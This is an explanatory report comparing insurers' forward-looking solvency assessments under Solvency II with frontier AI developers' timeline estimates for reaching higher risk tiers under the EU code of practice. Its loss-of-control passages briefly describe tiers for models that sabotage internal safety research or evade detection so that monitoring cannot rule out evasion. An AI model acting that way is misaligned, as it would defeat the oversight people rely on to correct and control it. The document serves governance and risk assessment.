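# Insurers' capital projections and AI developers' capability forecasts: how reliable they are and how supervisors can check them

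## What are an ORSA and a frontier AI risk report, and who reads them?

An own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA, is an insurer's forward-looking assessment of its risks and the capital it needs to cover them. Insurers in the European Union carry one out under Solvency II, the directive that has governed their capital and supervision since 2016. "Frontier AI risk report" is a looser term for several kinds of document in which developers of the most capable AI models describe the large-scale harm their models could do and the safeguards against it. Two of these, the Safety and Security Framework and the Safety and Security Model Report, come from a voluntary EU code of practice. The American developer Anthropic writes another, the Risk Report, under its own policy.

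An insurer projects its capital over the years of its business plan, and an AI developer that has signed the code estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. In both cases a public authority reads the forecast well before anyone can know whether it was right.

### Why an insurer holds capital

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, often decades later in life insurance. It sets aside an amount, called technical provisions, for the claims it expects. An unexpected run of storms can push claims above the provisions, and an unexpected fall in bond prices can shrink the assets that back them. Policyholders then depend on any assets the insurer has beyond what it owes them.

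The regulatory name for that cushion is own funds: the capital that an insurer may count towards its regulatory requirements, mainly its assets minus its liabilities. How much it needs is the Solvency Capital Requirement, or SCR. The rule is in Article 101 of Solvency II, which stands in full in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors. The SCR is the "Value-at-Risk" of an insurer's basic own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year. If L is the fall in those own funds over the coming year, the SCR is the smallest amount for which

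P(L > SCR) ≤ 0.5%

An insurer whose own funds exactly equal its SCR therefore has at most a 1-in-200 chance of losing more than those funds within the year, provided the calculation is right.

The solvency ratio is eligible own funds divided by the SCR, and an insurer whose ratio falls below 100% is in breach. Suppose an invented insurer has assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €900 million. The liabilities include a €20 million bond that can count as own funds because its holders rank behind the policyholders. Own funds are the €100 million difference between assets and liabilities plus the €20 million bond, or €120 million. With an SCR of €80 million, the ratio is 150%. If market losses reduce the assets by €30 million and the SCR is unchanged, own funds fall to €90 million and the ratio to 112.5%.

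The ratio covers only one year and counts new business only if the insurer expects to write it in the next 12 months, so a plan to double a motor portfolio over four years barely affects it. It also leaves out reputation risks and risks from strategic decisions, which Article 101 excludes from its definition of operational risk. And the 99.5% threshold doesn't show how large losses could be in the worst 0.5% of cases.

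### The three assessments in Article 45

The ORSA should cover much of what the SCR misses. Article 45 of the directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires each insurer to assess at least three things.

The ORSA starts with overall solvency needs, meaning the capital the insurer judges it needs given its risk profile, approved risk tolerance limits and business strategy. The guidelines in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) leave the method to the insurer, but call for a figure for that capital and a description of any other means of dealing with its material risks, including unquantifiable ones. The figure can differ from the SCR. A board that wants the insurer to survive a 1-in-1,000 year, or three bad years in a row, will usually arrive at a figure above the SCR.

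The insurer must also assess whether it complies continuously, not just on the reporting date, with its capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions. Under the guidelines, it considers the amount and quality of its own funds over the whole business planning period, and when parts of them fall due for repayment. Suppose the invented insurer's €20 million bond matures in year three. Unless the insurer replaces it, own funds fall to €100 million and the ratio falls from 150% to 125%, even if the insurer makes no losses. The year-by-year projection of capital comes from this part of the ORSA.

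Finally, the insurer assesses how significantly its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind the SCR calculation. An insurer may still calculate its SCR with a standard formula, even though the European Commission's memorandum on the detailed Solvency II rules presented the regime as a move away from "one-model-fits-all" requirements. A standard formula can fit an unusual insurer badly, such as one whose insured houses all stand along the same river. An insurer's own internal model can also rest on wrong assumptions. The guidelines allow the insurer to begin with a qualitative analysis and to stop there if the deviation is insignificant.

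Under Article 45, the ORSA does not set a capital requirement. If the invented insurer concludes that it needs €100 million, its SCR is still €80 million. The SCR changes only by other routes listed in the directive, such as the capital add-on that a supervisor can impose under Article 37. The insurer must still take the ORSA into account in its strategic decisions, and under the guidelines it should use the results in capital management, business planning and product design.

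Directive (EU) 2025/2 will soon add to the assessments an ORSA must contain. Insurers will have to analyse possible macroeconomic and financial-market developments and assess whether they can pay their obligations as they fall due, even under stress. Supervisors may request further work on risks to the financial system as a whole. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will also have to specify at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below two degrees and one well above. When they review those scenarios, they must take account of how well their earlier tools performed. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from the climate scenarios and may do the ORSA every two years instead of annually. The amendments apply from 30 January 2027 at the latest, according to Heluin, Laveaux and Munoz of the consultancy Deloitte.

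### AI models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of such models when the models carry "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reprints the Act's definition of the term. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies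 that build on the model.

The Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and the other chairs and vice-chairs wrote its Safety and Security chapter. The Code came out on 10 July 2025 and also has chapters on transparency and copyright. It is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. It is not a safe harbour, however, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that declines to sign still has every duty under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them, but it does not have the duties that exist only in the Code, such as the timeline estimate.

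In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list. The total somewhat overstates the chapter's reach, because the chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and many of the signatories are small firms.

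The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. By October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and asking for information does not mean it has found a breach.

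Signatories work out for themselves which systemic risks a model poses, but four are compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
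- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels, mainly of model capability, that require stated safeguards. It may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers do not suit them.

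### Framework, Model Report and Risk Report

A signatory uses the Framework, a company-level document, to explain how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. It states when it will run extra tests, what its tiers are, which safeguards each tier requires, and who in the organisation is responsible. It also includes its timeline estimate, which is the date or range of dates by which it expects to have a model above the highest tier it has reached. The signatory must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate.

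A Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. To justify releasing the model, it gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the safeguards, and the signatory's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report also describes, at a high level, how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. Unlike the timeline estimate, this description need not give a date for reaching any tier. Signatories update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

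Anthropic's Risk Reports are separate from the Code. Anthropic (2026) introduced them in February with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary company policy on catastrophic risk. Each report is meant to explain how the capabilities of Anthropic's models, the ways they might do harm and the safeguards in force fit together, and to assess the overall risk. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Risk Report can therefore contain useful evidence, but readers should not expect it to include the Code's timeline estimate.

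### Who reads them

| Document | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| ORSA supervisory report | The insurance supervisor | No duty to publish it; own funds and the SCR appear in a separate annual solvency report |
| Framework | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of internal approval | A summary, where systemic risk makes one necessary |
| Model Report | The AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market; only national security law can justify redactions | A summary, on the same condition |
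| Risk Report | Anyone; outside reviewers see a fuller version in some cases | The report itself, with some redactions, every three to six months |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It may have to wait up to 15 business days for a full Model Report if it has received an interim version and considers the signatory to be acting in good faith.

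The most important reader of an ORSA is the insurer's own board. Under the guidelines, the board steers the assessment, challenges the results and approves them before the conclusions go to the relevant staff. Besides the supervisory report, an insurer keeps an ORSA policy, a record of each assessment and an internal report. In an insurance group, the parent sends a group-wide report to the group's supervisor. EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) proposes shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including these, so the paperwork may get lighter.

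The readership inside an AI company is less settled. The Code has no equivalent of the internal ORSA report, but signatories must divide four responsibilities among their people: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Whoever is responsible for risk assurance tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate.

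Both regimes ask for claims about the future because remedies take time. Raising capital takes months, and it is hardest just after a large loss, when an insurer needs it most. In a consultation that opened in June 2014, the industry objected that the law did not prescribe scenario tests. EIOPA replied in January 2015 that insurers cannot plan for future developments without analysing possible scenarios, including very unfavourable ones. For AI developers, the safeguards for a higher risk tier have to work by the time a model reaches that tier. A signatory to the Code that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must act before going further with the model. Some safeguards may be years away. Anthropic cites a RAND report that rates protection of a model against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under a recital in the Code, the AI Office is to understand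 what signatories tell it about future developments as subject to change.

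## How does an insurer project its capital needs over its business plan?

An insurer starts from its current balance sheet, applies its business plan one year at a time, and works out how much capital it would have and how much it would need at the end of each year. It then repeats the calculation with bad events added.

EU law leaves most of the arithmetic to the insurer. Article 262 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, part of the detailed Solvency II rules, requires a forward-looking assessment of overall solvency needs but sets no formula or number of years to cover. Under the text in EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*, the insurer must consider the risks it faces or could face, including those from changes in its strategy or the economy, and the nature and quality of the capital or other resources that would cover them. It must also consider how far ahead its long-term risks reach, value its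 business on an appropriate basis, and take account of its internal controls and approved risk limits.

A second invented insurer sells one-year home and motor policies. It has own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million, so its solvency ratio is 150%. All its figures are made up.

### The planning horizon

Insurers commonly plan three to five years ahead, but neither Article 262 nor EIOPA's guidelines set a fixed period. Under the explanatory text in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017 on Guidelines on own risk* (2015), the projection must cover at least the insurer's own business planning period and take medium- and long-term risks into account where appropriate. A short plan captures most of a motor insurer's risks because the insurer can reprice its whole portfolio within 12 months, but a life insurer may have guaranteed a return for 30 years, which puts much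 of its risk beyond a five-year plan.

The projection normally starts from the same date as the insurer's SCR calculation. If the insurer then launches a new line of business, transfers a portfolio or makes a major change to its reinsurance, it may have to do a new assessment immediately instead of waiting for the next annual one.

### From premiums to own funds

The business plan supplies the first figures: how many policies the insurer expects to sell, at what price, and what it expects to pay in claims and expenses. For one-year policies, the yearly step is roughly

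own funds at year-end = own funds at the start + premiums − claims − expenses + investment return − tax − dividends + capital raised − capital repaid

In year one the invented insurer expects €200 million of premiums, €140 million of claims (including amounts set aside for claims it has not yet paid), €52 million of expenses and €8 million of investment return. After €4 million of tax, its profit is €12 million. It pays half of that as a dividend and keeps the other €6 million, which takes own funds to €156 million. It plans to increase premium income by 8% a year after that, but expects profit to stay at €12 million because it will have to keep prices low to win the business.

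A small error in these assumptions builds up over time. If claims are higher than assumed by 1% of premiums every year, own funds at the end of year three are almost €5 million lower after tax relief at 25%, which is most of a year's retained profit. EIOPA expects insurers to take such sensitivities into account when they project their capital needs.

Most business plans follow accounting rules, but own funds are calculated from the Solvency II balance sheet, so the insurer has to project that balance sheet as well. Assets grow with premiums and investment returns and shrink as the insurer pays claims, expenses and dividends. Technical provisions grow with new policies and fall as claims are settled. They also rise when interest rates fall, because the insurer discounts future payments to today's value. The effect hardly matters for a motor claim due next year, but it is large for long-term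 life insurance. An obligation to pay €100 in 30 years has a present value of about €55 at an interest rate of 2% and about €74 at 1%, an increase of about a third. A life insurer's projection can therefore depend more on its interest-rate assumption than on its sales plan.

EIOPA suggests a variation analysis to reconcile the business plan with the projected balance sheet. For instance, the analysis could show that own funds rose by less than the accounting profit because interest rates fell. To test compliance with the SCR, the insurer has to value everything on Solvency II principles. It may use other valuation methods to assess its overall solvency needs, but it must explain why they suit its business better and estimate how much difference they make.

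Dividends reduce own funds before shareholders receive them, because an insurer must deduct any dividend it can foresee. Some insurers have deducted the full year's dividend at once, while others have built up the deduction over the year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026), which amends the 2015 regulation, adopts the gradual method. By the end of June the invented insurer would deduct €3 million instead of €6 million, which raises its mid-year ratio by about three percentage points. The year-end ratio is the same under both methods.

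### Comparing the plan with the risk appetite

Suppose the SCR grows by 8% a year, in line with premiums. The projection then looks like this:

| Year-end | Own funds (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 100 | 150% |
| Year 1 | 156 | 108 | 144% |
| Year 2 | 162 | 117 | 139% |
| Year 3 | 168 | 126 | 133% |

The insurer makes a profit every year, yet its solvency ratio falls by 17 points because its own funds grow by about 4% a year and its SCR by 8%. To hold the ratio at 150% in year one, the insurer would have to retain its entire €12 million profit and pay no dividend. From year two, retaining the entire profit would not be enough.

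The board compares these ratios with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has agreed to accept. Suppose the board wants a ratio of at least 130% under the plan and at least 110% after a stress. The three-year plan meets the 130% target, but if the same trends continued, the ratio would fall to 128% in year four and below 100% in year ten. A board that sees only three years might approve growth that the insurer can't finance for long. To avoid this, the insurer could slow sales, pay smaller dividends, buy more reinsurance or raise capital.

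The insurer must also give this comparison to its supervisor. Article 306 of the 2015 regulation, of which *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report* (2020) is a UK copy, requires the insurer to report how its overall solvency needs compare with its regulatory capital requirements and own funds, and to state its methods and main assumptions. Stating the methods and assumptions matters most for the SCR column, because two competent insurers with the same plan could arrive at different figures.

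### Shortcuts for the future SCR

The SCR at the end of year three depends on what could happen in year four. To calculate it properly, the insurer would need a full description of the policies, reinsurance and investments it expects to have at that date. An insurer with an internal model has more to calculate. If it simulates 1,000 paths for the economy and, at each of three year-ends on each path, tests 10,000 outcomes for the following year, it has to value its balance sheet 30 million times. For life policies with guarantees, each valuation may need its own simulation.

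So insurers approximate their future capital needs. EIOPA accepts in the ORSA any simplification that Solvency II allows in the SCR calculation, provided the insurer meets the conditions for using it.

The crudest shortcut is to scale the whole SCR by one measure of size, such as premiums or technical provisions, as in the table above. It works if the business grows without changing shape. A better method is to project each type of risk separately and then combine the results. The standard formula combines its main risks with fixed correlations. With only two of them, underwriting risk U and market risk M, and a correlation of ρ, the calculation is

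SCR = √(U² + M² + 2ρUM)

If the invented insurer has underwriting risk of €75 million, market risk of €50 million and a correlation of 25%, its SCR is €100 million. This is less than the €125 million sum of the two risks because the worst storm and the worst market crash are unlikely to happen together.

If the insurer also plans to move money from bonds into shares, market risk rises to €80 million by year three, while underwriting risk still grows with premiums, to about €94 million. The formula then gives an SCR of €138 million and a ratio of about 122%. Scaling the whole SCR by premiums would still give €126 million and 133%, because the board's decision to move into shares doesn't change premiums. This shortcut therefore overstates the ratio by about 12 points.

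Projecting each risk separately can fail too. Suppose an insurer's 1-in-200 storm would cost €100 million, and a reinsurer pays everything between €20 million and €100 million, leaving the insurer with €20 million. After three years of 8% growth, the same storm would cost €126 million. Without extra cover, the insurer would pay the first €20 million and the €26 million above the reinsurer's limit, for a total of €46 million. If it had scaled its storm risk by premiums, which rose by 26%, it would have projected only €25 million.

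Life insurers often use a third method. They value the balance sheet in full for a limited number of cases, then fit a simpler formula to the results, using inputs such as interest rates and share prices. The formula is quick to calculate and usually accurate near the cases it was fitted to. But the SCR depends on extreme losses, and the insurer may have tested few cases that extreme, so the formula can be least accurate for the losses that determine the SCR.

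The direction of the error depends on the plan. If investments grow more slowly than premiums, for instance, scaling by premiums makes the SCR too high. An insurer can estimate the size of the error by doing one full calculation for a future year-end and comparing it with the shortcut. In the base plan, a projected SCR that is 5% too low would turn a true ratio of 127% in year three into a reported 133%, hiding a breach of the board's 130% target. If the plan itself is wrong, even a full calculation will give the SCR for a portfolio that the insurer never holds.

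### Stress scenarios

In a stress scenario, the insurer assumes that a set of adverse events happens, without predicting that it will, and calculates the effect on its projection. EIOPA expects insurers to test their material risks against a sufficiently wide range of stress scenarios where appropriate, and to test several scenarios whenever they write or revise a business plan. Insurers with internal models already run stress tests to validate those models, but they may need more for the ORSA.

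The invented insurer tests two events in year two. The first is a storm that costs it €12 million after reinsurance and tax, which reduces own funds from €162 million to €150 million. The storm also uses up part of the reinsurance cover, so the insurer would bear more of the loss from another storm, and the SCR for that year rises from €117 million to €122 million. The ratio is then 123%. The second event is a market fall that costs €18 million and leaves the SCR as planned. Own funds fall to €144 million and the ratio is again 123%. Both results are well above the 110% that the board wants after a stress.

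If both happen in the same year, own funds fall by €30 million to €132 million against an SCR of €122 million. The ratio is then 108%, below the insurer's target. Insurers run combined scenarios because each stress can look harmless when tested separately.

Simple addition may also understate the combined effect. An insurer that has to pay storm claims quickly might sell bonds while their prices are low, turning a temporary fall into a permanent loss. A reinsurer that has lost money in the same markets might fail to pay its share. Expected tax relief on a large loss lowers the SCR, but that relief usually requires future profits. A bad year can make those profits doubtful, which raises the SCR just as own funds fall. To model these links, the insurer has to make further assumptions, with few real cases to base them on.

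### Reverse stress tests

In a reverse stress test, the insurer starts with failure and looks for events that could cause it, whereas in an ordinary stress test it chooses the events and calculates the damage. Failure can mean breaching the SCR, running short of cash, or losing a credit rating that the insurer needs to keep getting business from brokers. EIOPA's guidelines require the insurer to describe in its ORSA policy how, and how often, it runs these tests.

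The invented insurer can take a ratio of 100% in year two as its point of failure. If the SCR has risen to €122 million, own funds would have to fall from the planned €162 million to €122 million to reach that ratio, a loss of €40 million. The storm accounts for €12 million of that, so the market loss would have to be €28 million, a little more than one and a half times the one in the stress scenario.

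The board can now discuss whether such a market fall is plausible and what else could cost €40 million, such as a large error in past claims estimates or a court ruling that raises injury payments on every open motor claim. The main benefit of working backwards is that it can uncover events like these, which were not among the stresses the insurer had chosen. The test doesn't show how likely failure is, though. Many combinations of events lead to a €40 million loss, and the insurer will examine only those its staff can think of.

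### Management actions

The figures so far assume that the insurer does not respond to its losses. In practice it would, and it may include in its projection the management actions it expects to take. If it cancels the €6 million dividend in year two, own funds after the combined stress are €138 million instead of €132 million, and the ratio rises from 108% to 113%, which meets the insurer's 110% target.

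Cancelling the dividend helps only if the insurer hasn't already paid it when the storm arrives. The benefit also may not last. Suppose profits return to plan in year three, the dividend resumes, and the SCR grows by 8% from its new level. The ratio then falls to 109%, below the target again, and the insurer would have to cancel a second dividend. A board that reads only the year-two figure wouldn't know this.

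EIOPA asks insurers to assess the financial effect of any action they rely on, the conditions it depends on, and how they would carry it out under financial stress. Raising capital is the hardest action to rely on. After the combined stress and the cancelled dividend, the invented insurer would need about €21 million more to get back to 130%. Under the guidelines, it should consider its access to capital markets, the state of those markets, how far it depends on particular investors, and whether other insurers would be trying to raise money at the same time. An insurer that belongs to a group may expect help from its parent, but the group then has to consider whether capital in one subsidiary is available to move to another.

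Some actions lower the SCR instead. Selling shares reduces market risk but locks in any losses. Buying more reinsurance after a bad storm season can be expensive, or impossible at short notice.

The supervisor can judge this more easily if the insurer shows each stress result before and after management actions. In the example, whether the insurer passes its own test depends entirely on a dividend decision that the board has not yet had to make. EIOPA expects insurers to keep an internal record that explains and justifies each planned action and describes its effect on the assessment.

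### What changes in January 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 has been in force since 28 January 2025, and its changes to the ORSA apply from 30 January 2027. Its climate rules turn into law a supervisory expectation that EIOPA set out in its April 2021 opinion on climate scenarios in the ORSA. According to Better Regulation, the draft opinion already called for at least two long-term scenarios where appropriate. EIOPA then issued application guidance, partly to reduce costs for small and medium-sized insurers, though Lowet puts its length at 140 pages. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) reports significant progress since then, but also important problems with quality, consistency and comparability.

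Climate scenarios are poorly suited to a business-plan projection. Over three years, ordinary variation in the weather will usually outweigh the effect of further warming, and a home insurer can raise its prices every year. Long-term scenarios are more useful for questions such as whether customers in a flood-prone area will still be able to afford cover in 2050. Climate change can still distort the near-term figures through the claims estimates. The European Commission warns in its 2026 regulation that insurers which rely too heavily on past data may underestimate what they owe policyholders. Own funds would then be overstated at the start of the projection and in every year after it. The regulation therefore requires insurers to have internal procedures to prevent such over-reliance where climate trends are concerned.

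Only some insurers will have to add the macroprudential analysis, which concerns the financial system as a whole. The draft selection criteria in EIOPA's *Final Report on draft RTS on macroprudential analyses in ORSA and PPP* (2025) combine a €20 billion asset threshold with risk tests that leave supervisors some discretion. Supervisors will study the analyses together, looking for problems that a single insurer can't easily see, and give feedback. For example, if 20 insurers all plan to sell the same kind of bond in a crisis, each plan may look sensible, but their combined sales would push down the price they were all counting on.

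Some insurers too large or complex for the automatic exemption will be able to get their supervisor's permission to do the ORSA, and so project their capital needs, less than once a year. They must normally have no more than €12 billion of life technical provisions or €2 billion of annual non-life premiums, depending on their business, and no more than 5% of their home market. They also need an appropriate margin above the SCR, which the supervisor judges partly against the target in the insurer's medium-term capital plan. According to the directive's text on EUR-Lex, they must declare that they plan no strategic change in the next three years that would alter their risk profile. The invented insurer meets the size limits, but its supervisor might hesitate over a plan that takes the ratio from 150% to 133%.

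Any projection made in 2026 has to allow for changes in the capital rules. The risk margin, a part of technical provisions that covers the cost of holding capital against insurance obligations, will be smaller. The directive reduces it by about 21% overall, and the 2026 regulation cuts it further for risks that decline over time. If the invented insurer has a risk margin of €10 million, the 21% cut adds about €2 million to own funds before tax and nearly two points to the year-one ratio. In the standard formula, the correlation between falling interest rates and losses on corporate bonds drops from 50% to 25%, which reduces the SCR of insurers exposed to both. The same regulation makes the interest-rate test harsher, because insurers will have to allow for negative rates. An insurer should show these effects separately from the results of its business plan, or the board may mistake a rule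 change for an improvement in the business.

As far as is publicly known in early October 2026, EIOPA has not yet replaced its 2015 guidelines on the ORSA. EIOPA (2026) asked for comments by 8 July on shortening them and 12 other sets of guidelines, and that consultation has closed. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, puts the proposed cuts at about 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA, and expects the revised versions to take effect on 30 January 2027. EIOPA considers the deleted text redundant or already part of normal practice. The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose response Hadjistyllis summarised, objects that insurers may follow a practice consistently only because a guideline exists. That worry is reasonable for capital projections, where the law prescribes little. EIOPA limited the consultation to cuts, so the shorter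 guidelines are unlikely to introduce a common method for projecting the SCR.

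## What must a frontier developer say about when its models will reach the next risk tier?

An insurer projects an amount of capital for each of several fixed dates. A developer that signs the Code of Practice instead estimates the date of an event that the Code specifies. For every systemic risk with tiers, the developer must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached.

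The duty to say when models will reach the next risk tier is in Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues. The measure is only a few lines long, but a lot depends on how a developer reads it.

### One estimate for each risk

A Framework needs a timeline estimate for each of the four compulsory risks and for any other risk for which the signatory has set tiers. A single date for "the next risk level" would not be enough, since a model can get much better at finding software flaws while its knowledge of biology barely changes.

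Some risks may have tiers that can't be ranked, although the measure assumes that one tier is always the highest reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has two separate tiers for loss of control. A model reaches one if it succeeds half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. It reaches the other if it could sabotage critical work inside the company, such as safety research. Neither tier is above the other, and a model could reach either first, so a developer with tiers like these would have to give two dates for one risk.

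### When a developer "has" a model

The forecast is about when a signatory will have the model. The natural reading is that unreleased models count, because a Framework must take account of models that the signatory is developing or using as well as those on the market.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, completes its tests in May and releases it in September. If the model is above the tier, it has been since March, although the developer couldn't know that until May and the public won't know until September at the earliest. The Code does not define "have", so a careful developer would state which of these dates it is estimating.

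The word "exceeds" is also ambiguous. A tier usually covers a wide band of ability, so if any improvement within it counted, the answer would nearly always be "our next model". A more sensible reading is that a model exceeds a tier when it reaches the next one up. METR reads it that way and calls this part of its sample "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

A signatory would also find it hard to defend giving no dates on the grounds that it has to give only those it can "reasonably foresee" and can't foresee any. The Code allows very wide ranges, and even "probably not before 2030" is an estimate. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and limit systemic risk.

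### Dates, ranges and probabilities

The Code requires a signatory to justify its estimate of when its models will reach the next risk tier and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The signatory may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts it produces with other providers.

A range without a probability is hard to interpret. "Between mid-2027 and the end of 2028" could come from a developer that is 50% sure of the range or from one that is 95% sure. METR's sample is more exact. It has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a chosen number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If T is the number of months until the crossing, the invented developer might fill in the percentiles as

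P(T ≤ 6) = 10%, P(T ≤ 15) = 50%, P(T ≤ 40) = 90%

Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance that its models will reach the next risk tier within six months and a 50% chance that they will within 15 months. It could consistently give a 70% chance for 24 months, because 24 months falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. A 30% chance for 24 months would contradict its 50% chance for 15 months, and the AI Office could spot that error without knowing anything about AI.

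The sample works less well if the developer's models may never reach the next tier. A developer that sees a 15% chance of abandoning frontier development first can't name a date by which its models are 90% likely to have reached the tier, because the probability never rises above 85%. It would have to say so, or state that its percentiles assume it continues frontier development.

METR also leaves blanks for the justification, the assumptions and the uncertainties, but doesn't suggest how to fill them. The most useful assumptions are those a reader can later check against events, such as "our next large training run starts in January 2027 and uses four times as much computing power as the last". The assumption that "progress continues at its recent rate" is less useful unless the developer explains how it measures that rate.

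Some safeguards have to be ready before a model reaches the next tier. METR's sample calls for stronger protection against theft before the company develops a model that reaches the cyber tier, but it calls for identity checks on users of the model's advanced cyber capabilities only before outside release. If training takes four months, the protection against theft has to be in place at least four months before the date the model is estimated to reach the tier.

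In November 2025 METR revised the sample to also cover California's frontier AI law and kept the section on timelines. METR says it does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Where the next tier lies

Each signatory defines its own tiers. Under Measure 4.1, it can use other metrics in addition to capabilities, such as estimates of risk or a model's propensities (what the model tends to do). For each risk, there must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

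A developer whose best model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a new one. METR's sample has a tier for models whose guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. A model is presumed to have reached this tier if it does about as well on the relevant tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all from 2025. METR notes that a company already at this tier needs a second one, and suggests a tier for models that could bring experts up to the standard of a leading state weapons programme.

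The Code does not specify how far above a developer's current models the new tier must be. A developer could set the tier low enough that it expects to reach it within months, or high enough that it expects to take years. Two developers with equally capable models and the same view of future progress could therefore honestly report very different dates. Signatories must justify their tiers in the Framework, so the AI Office can question a tier that looks too remote.

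OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document, has three tiers for each of three risks. The first covers modest abilities, such as minor help to experts in biology. The upper two are more demanding:

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing what limits the scale of their attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
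| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out evasion |

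The date depends heavily on whether these definitions join abilities with "or" or "and", because a tier that needs only one of two abilities will usually come sooner than a tier that needs both. Suppose a developer gives each of two abilities a 40% chance of appearing within two years. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 64% and the chance of both is 16%. In practice the abilities would probably arrive together more often than that, which would bring both figures closer to 40%.

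OpenAI's second biological and chemical tier also usefully compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't move as public tools improve. The first tier's standard, a comparison with "publicly available" information, gets harder to meet every time another company releases a good model.

Even so, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making what it calls a holistic judgement, not from test scores alone. Its tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability, against pass levels it sets in advance. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule this out. A forecast of when OpenAI can no longer rule out Tier 3 could therefore be a year or more earlier than a forecast of when a model can do what Tier 3 describes, so a timeline estimate should make clear which it is.

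A developer can also reach the next tier without training a new model. OpenAI treats a model's best performance in one round of tests as a lower bound on its capability, since better tools or methods may later improve the same model's performance. The developer might then discover that one of its models has been in the higher tier for months.

The document has no usable tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true, but the Code still requires measurable tiers, and without them OpenAI cannot forecast when its models will reach the next one.

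### New evidence and changed plans

Signatories must monitor their models after release to see whether the risks remain acceptable. Under Measure 3.5, they must also use best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates. The Code suggests sources such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, public leaderboards, and searches of software repositories and known malware. Unless a model is similarly safe to an established one, or safer, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

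This evidence is most useful for judging how far today's models are from the next tier. If outside testers get a released model to carry out attacks that the developer's own tests indicated it couldn't, the next tier is probably closer than the Framework suggests. The evidence is less useful for judging models still in training, which are likely to reach the next tier first.

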